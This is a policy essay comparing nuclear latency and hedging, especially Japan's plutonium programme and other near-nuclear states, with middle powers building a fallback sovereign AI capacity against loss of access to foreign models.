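# Nuclear latency as a model for middle powers' sovereign AI capacity

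## What do nuclear latency and sovereign AI mean?

A state has nuclear latency if it could make nuclear weapons with the plants, materials and specialists it already has, but has not made any. Japan is the standard example. Sovereign AI is a newer and much looser term for a country's ability to run, adapt or build AI without depending on foreign companies. Ward-Jackson and McBride connected the two ideas in May 2026, when they urged Europe to acquire an "AI latency" modelled on the nuclear kind in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. The case for this grew stronger in June, after the US government briefly cut off foreign access to two leading American models.

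### Why a power industry can feed a weapons programme

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 per cent. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the same centrifuges can produce uranium at both levels.

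The step from reactor fuel to weapon material is shorter than you might expect from the percentages. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238 to bring those seven up to 5 per cent of the total. Going from 5 to 90 per cent means removing only about 132 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing about four. This is why other governments worry about a stockpile at 20 or 60 per cent long before anyone has made weapons-grade material.

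Plutonium forms inside reactors, when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and decays into plutonium-239. It stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste products until a reprocessing plant separates it. A power company may want this done because a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides (MOX) works as reactor fuel. But separation also removes most of the delay in making a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, publishes estimates of how long a state would need to turn various materials into metal weapon components. Its 2022 glossary gives one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, one to three weeks for separated plutonium oxide, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. These fast-case figures assume that the state has already built the conversion plants, rehearsed the process and finished every other part of the device.

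Enrichment and reprocessing began as military technologies (Carlson, 2021), and the difficulty of mastering them remains a major obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that masters either one for its power stations has overcome that obstacle, whatever its intentions. More countries may soon do so. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) reports growing requests for access to enrichment, as governments planning to deploy small reactors seek a secure fuel supply.

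One common measure of how close a state is to a bomb is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. The agency uses these figures to plan how often its inspectors must visit a plant. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains why it is wrong to treat them, as people often do, as the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it does not have the money to do so.

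The other measure, breakout time, has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it is the time from a decision to build until the state has enough fissile material for one weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to these calculations, stresses that this material is still a gas. The state must then convert it to metal, shape a core, surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the whole into something that can deliver it. In the wide sense, breakout time includes that work, which can add a lot of time. In March 2022 a US official put Iran's narrow breakout time at as little as one week; in April another official estimate, given to the Congressional Research Service, put the remaining weapons work at about a year. Neither figure accounts for secret plants, which Washington long thought Iran was more likely to use. The narrow measure is popular partly because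 outsiders can count centrifuges and kilograms of material but not know-how.

### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and has been in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026). All other members commit, in Article II, not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.

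In exchange they get Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every member to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. They also get a promise in Article VI that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III requires non-weapon states to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA verifies that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency relies on the risk of early detection to deter diversion and does not claim to give absolute assurance. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member makes that judgement itself but must explain it to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

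Article II is less clear than it looks about how much the non-weapon states gave up. The treaty does not define "manufacture". The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes that it also does not define "nuclear weapon" or identify what evidence would show that a state is trying to make one. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, recounts that after considerable debate the negotiators settled on a set of tests called the Foster Criteria, after the American official William Foster. Under these tests, the purpose of an activity decides whether it counts as manufacture. This rule is reasonable but very hard to apply, because a centrifuge looks the same whatever its owner intends.

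The result is a grey zone between an ordinary fuel industry and a bomb. The nonproliferation analysts Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, argue that allowing this zone was one of the concessions needed to secure the treaty. Many governments in the 1960s would renounce weapons only if they kept the option of building them in an emergency, so the treaty did not ban producing and stockpiling weapons-usable material under inspection. The drafters accepted this because they thought such material was hard to make and harder to hide, and because they expected that non-weapon states would mostly not stockpile it. Centrifuges have since weakened the first of those assumptions. The inspections also leave a gap, because the agency's mandate covers nuclear material and no international body has a standing mandate to examine warhead design or delivery vehicles.

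### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton use three terms to distinguish states in the grey zone. Latency is the build-up of weapons-relevant capability through peaceful or other military programmes, without intending to create a weapons option. Hedging is deliberate, in that the state develops the means to build weapons but chooses, for now, to go no further. A threshold state could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton treat the threshold as the most advanced form of hedging. They expect a state there to have made progress not only on nuclear material but also on the warhead, the delivery vehicle, the military organisation to handle the weapon, and a political strategy for exploiting its position while holding back.

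Latency also has an upper limit. A state passes it once it has produced cores and weapon components, even if it has never assembled them. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s, hours or days from a usable bomb, or, in the usual phrase, a "screwdriver turn away".

Only intention separates latency from hedging in this scheme, so two countries with identical plants can fall into different categories. A country can also move from latency to hedging without building anything, if a new cabinet comes to see an existing reprocessing plant as a weapons option. This makes the distinction hard to verify. The threshold is at least expressed as a number, although Levite and Dalton concede that estimates vary with who is making them and what they want to prove. The lower end of their range is about the length of the treaty's notice period, so a threshold state that gave notice would not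 need much longer than that period to build a weapon.

Many authors use these terms differently. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, whatever its motive. They find 32 such states over the whole nuclear age. Ten have or once had nuclear weapons, another 17 ran weapons programmes at some point, and the other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) only ever had a nuclear energy industry. Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis suggests that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity are the main drivers of latency, and that energy needs generally matter little. By Levite and Dalton's definitions, many of the 32 states were hedging or going further.

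Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, treats latent capability as something a government can use deliberately to gain leverage over an adversary. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* uses the term more loosely, calling latency in some sense the default condition of modern geopolitics, on the grounds that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, had already argued that journalists, diplomats and scholars exaggerate how many states could build a bomb quickly, and that political scientists often measure the wrong things. Because definitions vary so much, a claim that latency deters or provokes attack may rest on 32 countries or only a handful, and those countries may have wanted a weapons option or merely electricity.

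### Compute, models and sovereignty

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that applies them. In training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, code or images and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both require compute, which strictly means processing work but in policy debates usually means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity behind it. Training one of the largest models occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. Answering one question takes a few chips a few seconds, although answering a whole country's questions takes many chips every day. A state can therefore have enough compute to run a good model but far too little to train one.

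The frontier is the set of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can fall behind it without getting worse. American and Chinese companies dominate it, which makes the United States and China the supplier states. Middle powers here are advanced or well-funded states that host no frontier developer. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. The customer has no copy of the model it depends on, and the developer, or a government with authority over the developer, can end the service remotely.

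Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the weights, as Meta has done with LLaMA and the Chinese company Alibaba with Qwen. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The developer can't recall those copies, but it can decline to publish the next version. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller body of data, for instance in a national language. In distillation, a related technique, engineers train one model, usually smaller, on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up part of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. A country that hopes to distil a foreign closed model therefore has to collect its outputs while it still has access.

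"Sovereign AI" has no agreed meaning. In its most demanding form, it means domestic control of the whole chain, from chips through data centres to models. Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that a European version would take $300 billion and a decade of sustained investment, and they consider the goal unrealistic. A more modest version is a national model trained at home, perhaps on imported chips. At the other extreme, they place economists such as Luis Garicano, who would have Europe adopt foreign AI quickly and collect the economic gains. That would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on if it lost access. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a middle course, the capacity to build or deploy a "good enough" substitute quickly in a crisis.

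They call this latency, but a government would be building it deliberately, as insurance, so in Levite and Dalton's terms it is hedging. "AI hedging" is the more accurate name for the policy, and "AI latency" for the capacity it creates. That capacity should give the state a fallback model that is below the frontier but that it can run or build for itself. The natural measure of success is rebuild time, the time from the cut-off to a working domestic replacement. It corresponds to breakout time in the wide sense, because it includes turning stored chips into a working service, just as breakout time includes turning enriched gas into a bomb.

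### What is held back, and from whom

A nuclear hedger withholds a weapon from its own armed forces. It fears an attack, or that its protector will not come to its aid. Levite and Dalton link the current revival of interest in hedging among American allies to the fear that Washington will withdraw from its security arrangements. In the AI case, the danger is that a supplier state withholds a service from foreign customers who had been using it, so that ministries, companies and perhaps armed forces lose a tool they have come to rely on. Under both policies, a state pays for plants, people and stocks before a crisis so that it can act faster if an outside guarantee or supply fails.

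A nuclear hedger chooses not to build a bomb. Fuhrmann says everyone understands that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could build one quickly if they wished. Few people would say that most middle powers could quickly build a frontier AI model, and Ward-Jackson and McBride themselves say the frontier is out of Europe's reach because of the capital, energy and research it requires. A nuclear hedger can use its reserve to build the weapon itself, while most middle powers could use an AI reserve only to produce something weaker than the service they lost.

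## How did Japan stay able to build nuclear weapons without building them?

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and Eisaku Sato became prime minister of Japan the following month. In January 1965 Sato privately told US President Lyndon Johnson that if China had the bomb, he personally thought Japan should have it too. Johnson assured him that the United States would protect Japan. Sato never started a weapons programme. Over the next decade he and his successors publicly renounced the bomb, while trying to ensure that the promise restricted Japan's nuclear industry as little as possible.

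### Renouncing the bomb, 1967 to 1976

In December 1967 Sato told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The Diet endorsed this policy, known as the three non-nuclear principles, by resolution in 1971, but no statute contains it. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 does legally limit the industry to peaceful nuclear work. Japan's constitution is pacifist, but governments from the 1950s onwards have held that it would permit a minimal nuclear force for self-defence.

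Early in 1968 Sato presented the principles as part of a policy that also included nuclear disarmament, reliance on the American nuclear deterrent and the promotion of nuclear power. Japan renounced nuclear weapons of its own but still planned to build plants that could separate plutonium. Sato compromised on the third principle in November 1969. In exchange for Okinawa's return, he signed a secret minute with President Richard Nixon that let the United States bring nuclear weapons back to the island in an emergency.

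Meanwhile the government had been studying whether Japan could build a bomb. *The Costs and Benefits of Japan's Nuclearization* (Kase, 2001) describes a secret study that the Cabinet Research Office, the prime minister's intelligence staff, commissioned from a group of academics. In the first part, finished in 1968, they concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs fairly easily but would struggle to deliver them. In the second, finished in 1970, they advised against building them because an arsenal would be expensive, would alarm the neighbours and isolate Japan diplomatically, and would not protect a small country with its people and industry packed into a few cities. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the Defence Agency in 1970 and later became prime minister, recalled in his memoirs that he had ordered a study too. His experts thought developing nuclear weapons would take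 five years and cost 200 billion yen, but Japan had nowhere to test them.

In September 1969 a planning committee of senior Foreign Ministry diplomats drew up an internal outline of foreign policy, which people now quote more often than any other document on Japanese intentions. They proposed that Japan should not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the non-proliferation treaty, but should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and prevent anyone from interfering with that potential. This is explicit hedging, although there is no sign that the cabinet ever adopted the paper. It shows what some senior officials wanted while Tokyo was still debating the terms of the treaty.

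Japan signed the treaty in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Some conservatives in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party did not want to give up the option of building nuclear weapons for the treaty's initial 25-year term. Industry objected that international inspectors would burden Japanese plants more heavily than those of its competitors in western Europe, which had their own regional inspectorate, Euratom. The government ratified only after it had negotiated comparable treatment. It probably took opposition from both groups to delay ratification for six years.

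### Reprocessing with Washington's permission

The next threat to Japan's plutonium programme came from the United States, its protector. In 1977 Japan was about to start up its first reprocessing plant, built with French technology at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. The United States had supplied most of the fuel to be reprocessed there, and under a 1968 agreement Japan could not reprocess that fuel until both governments had determined that inspectors could safeguard the work effectively. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and in April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and pressed other countries to do the same.

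Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda refused to give up the Tokai plant. He argued that Japan, with almost no oil or uranium of its own, needed plutonium more than the Americans did, and that Washington was not treating West Germany the same way. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, and that Japan would postpone a facility for turning the product into pure plutonium oxide. Japanese engineers later developed a method that combines the plutonium solution with an equal amount of uranium before drying it, producing a mixed powder. A state that wanted a bomb would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium, which takes time but is much easier than reprocessing spent fuel.

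The United States renewed its permission piecemeal for a decade. A new agreement, in force from July 1988, gave Japan thirty years' advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel and use the plutonium at listed facilities. Few other countries have such terms, and South Korea has repeatedly asked for them. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rose significantly, and to demand the return of material if Japan broke the agreement. Since July 2018 the agreement has continued automatically, but either side can end it with six months' notice.

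Japan's plutonium industry developed using imported fuel, under a licence that the United States could suspend. That made it an odd basis for insurance against American abandonment. The licence was valuable because it lasted long enough for utilities to plan around it. A middle power that intends to build an AI reserve from imported chips would have reason to look at Japan's reliance on this licence before the size of its plutonium stockpile.

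The large plant that the agreement was meant to serve still does not work. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a company owned mainly by the electric utilities, began building it at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. The plant separated about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium during trial runs from 2006 to 2008, but the equipment that turns liquid waste into glass kept failing. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a new regulator imposed stricter rules. By June 2025 the plant was more than 25 years late, according to The Japan Times' *Construction of Tohoku nuclear-fuel reprocessing plant ongoing after 30 years* (2025).

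The company has moved the completion date 27 times, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (May 2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor says the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman says the date stands. Even on the company's own schedule, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would produce its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. Tokai's operator is dismantling that plant, so Japan, the standard example of a latent state, currently has no reprocessing plant in operation.

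### What 44.4 tonnes amounts to

Japan has a great deal of separated plutonium from earlier reprocessing, mostly of fuel that its utilities sent to Britain and France. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the stock at the end of 2025. The figures on the right are that stock divided by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Location | Separated plutonium, end of 2025 | Significant quantities |
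| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 9,911 kg | about 1,240 |
| Britain | 21,693 kg | about 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 kg | about 1,600 |
| Total | 44,392 kg | about 5,550 |

Only the material in the table's first row matters for a rapid programme, and it is enough for well over a thousand warheads. The other 78 per cent is in two nuclear-weapon states, which would have to ship it to a Japan that was openly building a bomb. Widely quoted totals, like the one in the last row, include both. For example, 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*, citing the Russian agency TASS, reports that Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association says the stock is theoretically enough for several thousand warheads, which is correct for the stock as a whole.

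The figure in that row can mislead. It grew by 1.3 tonnes in 2025, although Japan separated no plutonium that year, because finished fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station. About 7 tonnes of the stock in Japan is powder or material still being made into fuel. Most of the remaining 2.9 tonnes is in completed fuel assemblies, which a weapons programme would have to take apart and dissolve. The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for converting plutonium oxide also covers mixtures with uranium, although the agency expects those to take closer to three weeks.

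The isotopes in Japan's plutonium would also make weapons harder to build, mainly for a beginner without nuclear tests. Weapons designers prefer plutonium with at least about 93 per cent plutonium-239. In Japan's domestic stock, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up 67 per cent, and the rest is largely plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the core is fully compressed, so that the weapon partly fails. Reactor-grade material also produces more heat and radiation. The US Department of Energy nevertheless concluded in 1997 that even a simple design using it would yield at least one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced weapons state could make reliable, powerful weapons from it. Some in the Japanese industry long maintained that it was useless for weapons. Japan used to own some better material for research,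 but in 2016 it shipped 331 kg of plutonium, part of it weapons-grade, to the United States.

Estimates of how quickly Japan could build nuclear weapons differ mostly because a warhead and a means of delivery are separate problems. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months". In December 2006 the Sankei newspaper reported on an internal government paper which estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen. Some of the gap comes from the paper's assumption that Japan would build a special reactor to make better plutonium. A crude device and a compact missile warhead are also different goals. Japan has solid-fuel space rockets and has brought capsules back from space, so it has much of the engineering needed for delivery, but it has no tested warhead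 and no known military unit preparing to handle one. Levite and Dalton also find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option.

Finally, the plutonium is under inspection. The IAEA again concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use. The Cabinet Office's accounts list 3.2 kg as unaccounted for at the reprocessing plants in 2025, less than half a significant quantity. Accounting this closely would be harder if Rokkasho were operating. Specialists usually put the measurement error at large reprocessing plants at around 1 per cent of throughput, which would be 32 kg a year, or four significant quantities, if Rokkasho processed 3.2 tonnes. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and sampling. The public sees less than the inspectors do. Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, a note for an anti-nuclear group, complains that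 since 2022 the official figures have merged different operators' holdings and given less detail about each process.

### Hedge, energy policy or inertia?

Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) classes Japan as an "insurance hedger", a state that keeps the option to build nuclear weapons in case of a particular danger, usually that its protector will desert it, and lets the protector know. The history offers some support. Sato brought up nuclear weapons with Johnson and received a promise of protection. Diplomats then proposed preserving the potential to build them in 1969. Prime Minister Tsutomu Hata told reporters in 1994 that Japan had the capability to possess nuclear weapons. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said Japan should keep its reactors because the ability to produce a warhead quickly was a tacit deterrent.

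Statements of this kind prove that Japanese leaders knew what the industry could do and that some of them liked it, but not that anyone designed it for that purpose. Japan's planners wanted plutonium as early as 1956, eight years before China's test, because they expected uranium to be scarce and hoped to run the country on breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. The oil shock of 1973 strengthened the case, and utilities signed large reprocessing contracts with Britain and France. But the breeders failed. The prototype, Monju, leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and barely ran again, and the government abandoned it in 2016. Ordinary reactors could burn some of the plutonium as mixed-oxide fuel, but that programme also ran late. On this account, the stockpile is plutonium that Japan obtained for its reactors but could not use as planned. Japan also left most of it abroad,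 which is hard to explain if the government was collecting material for bombs.

The energy account doesn't explain why Japan continued the programme after uranium turned out to be plentiful and reprocessing expensive. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), Jacques Hymans explained this by the growth since the 1950s in the number of actors able to block a change of nuclear policy, including ministries, utilities, regulators and local governments. Aomori is the clearest case. In a 1998 memorandum, Japan Nuclear Fuel promised the prefecture and Rokkasho village that it would remove the spent fuel stored there if reprocessing became impossible. If Tokyo cancelled the reprocessing plant, thousands of tonnes of fuel might have to go back to power stations whose storage pools were already filling up, and the reactors could then have to close. In 2012 the government proposed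 to phase out nuclear power by the 2030s but kept reprocessing, partly because Aomori objected. Hymans's argument also implies that the same actors could obstruct a decision to build a bomb.

Many of the facts fit all three accounts, which is why the dispute has lasted so long. The best test would be activity that only a weapons option needs, such as plutonium metal production, implosion experiments or planning for nuclear forces. No public evidence of any of these has appeared since the early paper studies. Rokkasho's delays are also evidence against deliberate hedging, but weak evidence, since a hedger with material for a thousand weapons would not be in a hurry for more. Most likely, energy policy created the capability and domestic politics preserved it, while some officials and politicians valued the option and occasionally mentioned it. Deliberate hedging is easiest to document around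 1969, and the case for it in later decades depends mostly on what politicians said.

Over the next few years, it may become harder to explain Japan's plutonium stockpile by its energy needs. In July 2018 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stockpile, then about 47 tonnes. Under the plans it reviewed this March, the total falls to 43.6 tonnes in March 2028, then rises to as much as 45 tonnes a year later, once Rokkasho is running (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026). Takahama, the only station due to load new mixed-oxide fuel in this period, would use about 0.7 tonnes in each of the next two years and none in the third. If Rokkasho reached 3.2 tonnes a year and consumption stayed near 0.7 tonnes, Japan would add about 300 significant quantities to the stockpile each year, despite its policy of reducing it.

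### What has held Japan back

The American guarantee removes the main reason for a Japanese bomb. It has done so from the start, when Sato accepted Johnson's assurance, and the academics of 1970 also assumed that Japan could rely on American weapons for protection. Nobody can show that Japan would have built a bomb without the alliance, but Japanese leaders mostly discussed building one after something had shaken their confidence in the alliance or a new weapon had appeared in the region.

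Public opinion makes it politically harder for Japan's government to build nuclear weapons. In *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, the journalist Jesse Johnson (2026) reports that an Asahi newspaper poll in April 2026 found 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the three non-nuclear principles and 21 per cent wanted to revise them. The question covered all three principles together, so some of the 21 per cent may only want to let American weapons in, and support for a Japanese bomb is probably lower than 21 per cent.

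Japan could not use its main stocks without inspectors catching it early. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's annual summary of safeguards work, *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), 2,177 holders of controlled material filed 4,958 accounting reports in 2025, and national inspectors spent 144 person-days at 127 facilities and other sites, up from 114 person-days the year before. The IAEA also carries out its own inspections. A government that decided to build a weapon would have to assume that Washington, Beijing and everyone else would know within weeks.

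Japan would suffer if a weapons programme were discovered, partly because it mines no uranium. Its agreements with the United States, Australia, Canada and other suppliers restrict what they sell to peaceful uses, so a weapons programme could lead them to cut off fuel and demand the return of material. Before the Fukushima accident, when reactors generated close to 30 per cent of the country's electricity, losing the fuel supply would have been crippling. In fiscal 2024 they generated less than a tenth. The threat of losing fuel is therefore a weaker deterrent than it was, though it will strengthen if Japan restarts more reactors. The wider trade sanctions that a bomb might provoke would hurt however much nuclear power Japan uses.

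### The review of the third principle, 2025 to 2026

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and soon began reconsidering the three principles, specifically the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, as part of a revision of the country's main security documents. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة*, she wrote in a 2024 book that Japan should keep its promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but that a strict ban on their entry might be unrealistic for a country that expects American nuclear protection.

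In November 2025 Tetsuo Saito, leader of Komeito, the Liberal Democrats' former coalition partner, urged her in parliament to drop the review, and some officials opposed any change, according to Jiji Press in *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles*. A month later one of her security advisers caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government did not take up his suggestion, but cabinet members have since spoken more openly about the subject. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called nuclear weapons a topic that Japan "cannot avoid". Johnson points out that sitting ministers rarely say this.

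Takaichi has avoided committing to a wording. On 14 October she told a parliamentary committee that the government was upholding the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the documents should word them, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua based on the Nikkei newspaper. By 11 November the government was considering a formal exception for national emergencies, according to News On Japan's *Japan Considers Emergency Exception to Nuclear Weapons Ban*.

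The exception would let American ships carrying nuclear weapons call temporarily at Japanese ports when the government judged that it could not otherwise defend the country, according to Blueconomy's *Giappone, il governo accelera sulla revisione dei principi non nucleari*, an Italian summary of Japanese reports. Every government has left this option open since 2010, when the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that in such an emergency the government of the day would have to decide for itself and explain its decision to the people. Writing the exception into a strategy document would still make it easier to plan port calls with Washington in advance, which may soon matter because the US navy is developing a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for its submarines.

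None of this would shorten the time Japan needs to build a bomb. The reported exception concerns American weapons and leaves the ban on production in place, although Dai accuses the Takaichi cabinet of trying to build up Japan's nuclear potential. The exception could weaken the case for a Japanese bomb if it makes the American guarantee more convincing. The greater risk is that a cabinet that has rewritten one principle may find it easier to reopen the other two. The government intends to finish the documents by the end of 2026.

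## What happened to other states that came close to the bomb?

Japan built its plutonium industry with American consent. South Korea and Taiwan, American allies that faced more immediate threats than Japan, tried to acquire the same technology in the 1970s, and Washington stopped both. By Levite and Dalton's count, about thirty states explored nuclear weapons, or the option of building them, between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most gave up early and a few built the bomb. Hardly any stayed for long at the point where they could have built one within months.

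### Two allies that Washington stopped

In July 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw some of its troops, and in 1971 an infantry division left. President Park Chung Hee, who feared an attack from the North, started a secret nuclear weapons programme. South Korea had no means of separating plutonium, so it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, American officials watched such sales more closely. They pressed France to cancel and warned Seoul that it could lose American protection if it continued. By early 1976 the sale had collapsed. South Korea had ratified the non-proliferation treaty in April 1975, but Park was still talking publicly about nuclear weapons that June, and some work went on until about 1981.

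South Korea never came close to having enough plutonium for a weapon, but its scientists carried out small experiments that the country failed to report to the IAEA. In 1982 they separated a few milligrams of plutonium, and in 2000 they used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The uranium amounted to less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity. When the government disclosed the work in 2004, it said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but its board made no formal finding of non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, thought politics was the main reason for that decision. The same board sent Iran's case to the UN Security Council in 2006, but Iran had hidden far more.

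Taiwan, which began its programme after China's 1964 test, got further. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that supplied the plutonium for India's explosion. At full power the reactor could produce roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year. According to Levite and Dalton, Taiwanese officials said quite explicitly that they wanted to reach the threshold and stop there. In 1976 and 1977, after reports of secret reprocessing work, the United States made Taiwan dismantle its laboratory and promise not to do any more reprocessing work.

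The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980 but kept selling the island weapons and reactor fuel, so it still had considerable leverage. Taiwan later secretly resumed work on reprocessing. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. Within months, Taiwan shut down the institute's reactor under American pressure.

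Both countries started their programmes because they feared losing American protection, and ended them when the United States threatened to withdraw it sooner. The threat worked because both were still years from a bomb. A government that gave up American protection in 1976 would have had no replacement for most of a decade, while a hostile neighbour knew it was trying to build a bomb.

### What Sweden and Italy received

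Sweden was neutral and had its own uranium. In the 1950s its military researchers studied how to build a bomb, while its engineers planned heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The United States offered civil nuclear cooperation, including enriched fuel for a different type of reactor. The fuel was cheap, but Sweden could use it only for peaceful purposes, so the offer weakened both the economic case for the heavy-water reactors and the prospects of using them to make plutonium for a bomb. Levite and Dalton think Sweden also obtained a tacit commitment that the American nuclear umbrella would cover it.

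Swedish politicians needed little inducement to give up the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided over it, and the party's women's federation strongly opposed it. The government put off the decision and officially limited researchers to studying how to protect the country against nuclear weapons. Sweden signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968. In 2012 it shipped its remaining separated plutonium, about 3 kg, to the United States.

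Italy had much less to give up. In late 1957 its defence minister began secret talks with his French and West German counterparts about producing nuclear weapons jointly. Levite and Dalton treat this as a case of a government moving towards the bomb so that others will offer it something in return for stopping. Italy received a place in NATO's nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons on an ally's territory and trains the ally's forces to deliver them in a war.

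This reading has two problems. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the joint project when he returned to power in France in June 1958, so Italy had little left to renounce. And NATO had already decided in December 1957 to station American warheads and missiles in Europe, mainly because the Soviet launch of Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets could reach America. Italy may have received what Washington intended to offer anyway. If its hint did help, Italy's leverage came from its willingness to join another country's programme, since it had no enrichment or reprocessing plant of its own.

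### India's long pause

India refused to join the non-proliferation treaty because it objected to the division of members into two classes. It exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test "peaceful". The test broke no treaty, although Canada held that India had broken a promise about how it would use a reactor Canada had supplied. Nobody attacked India's plants, but Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten and coordinate their rules. In 1978 the US Congress passed a law that led to the end of American fuel shipments to an Indian power station.

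After its 1974 test, India waited a surprisingly long time to build weapons. Levite and Dalton judge that it probably did not begin manufacturing them until the late 1980s or early 1990s. In May 1998 it tested five devices and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state, and Pakistan carried out its own tests later that month. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions on India, but the United States lifted most of its sanctions within about three years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main consequence for India was therefore some three decades of restricted nuclear trade, which resulted mostly from the 1974 test, before it had an arsenal.

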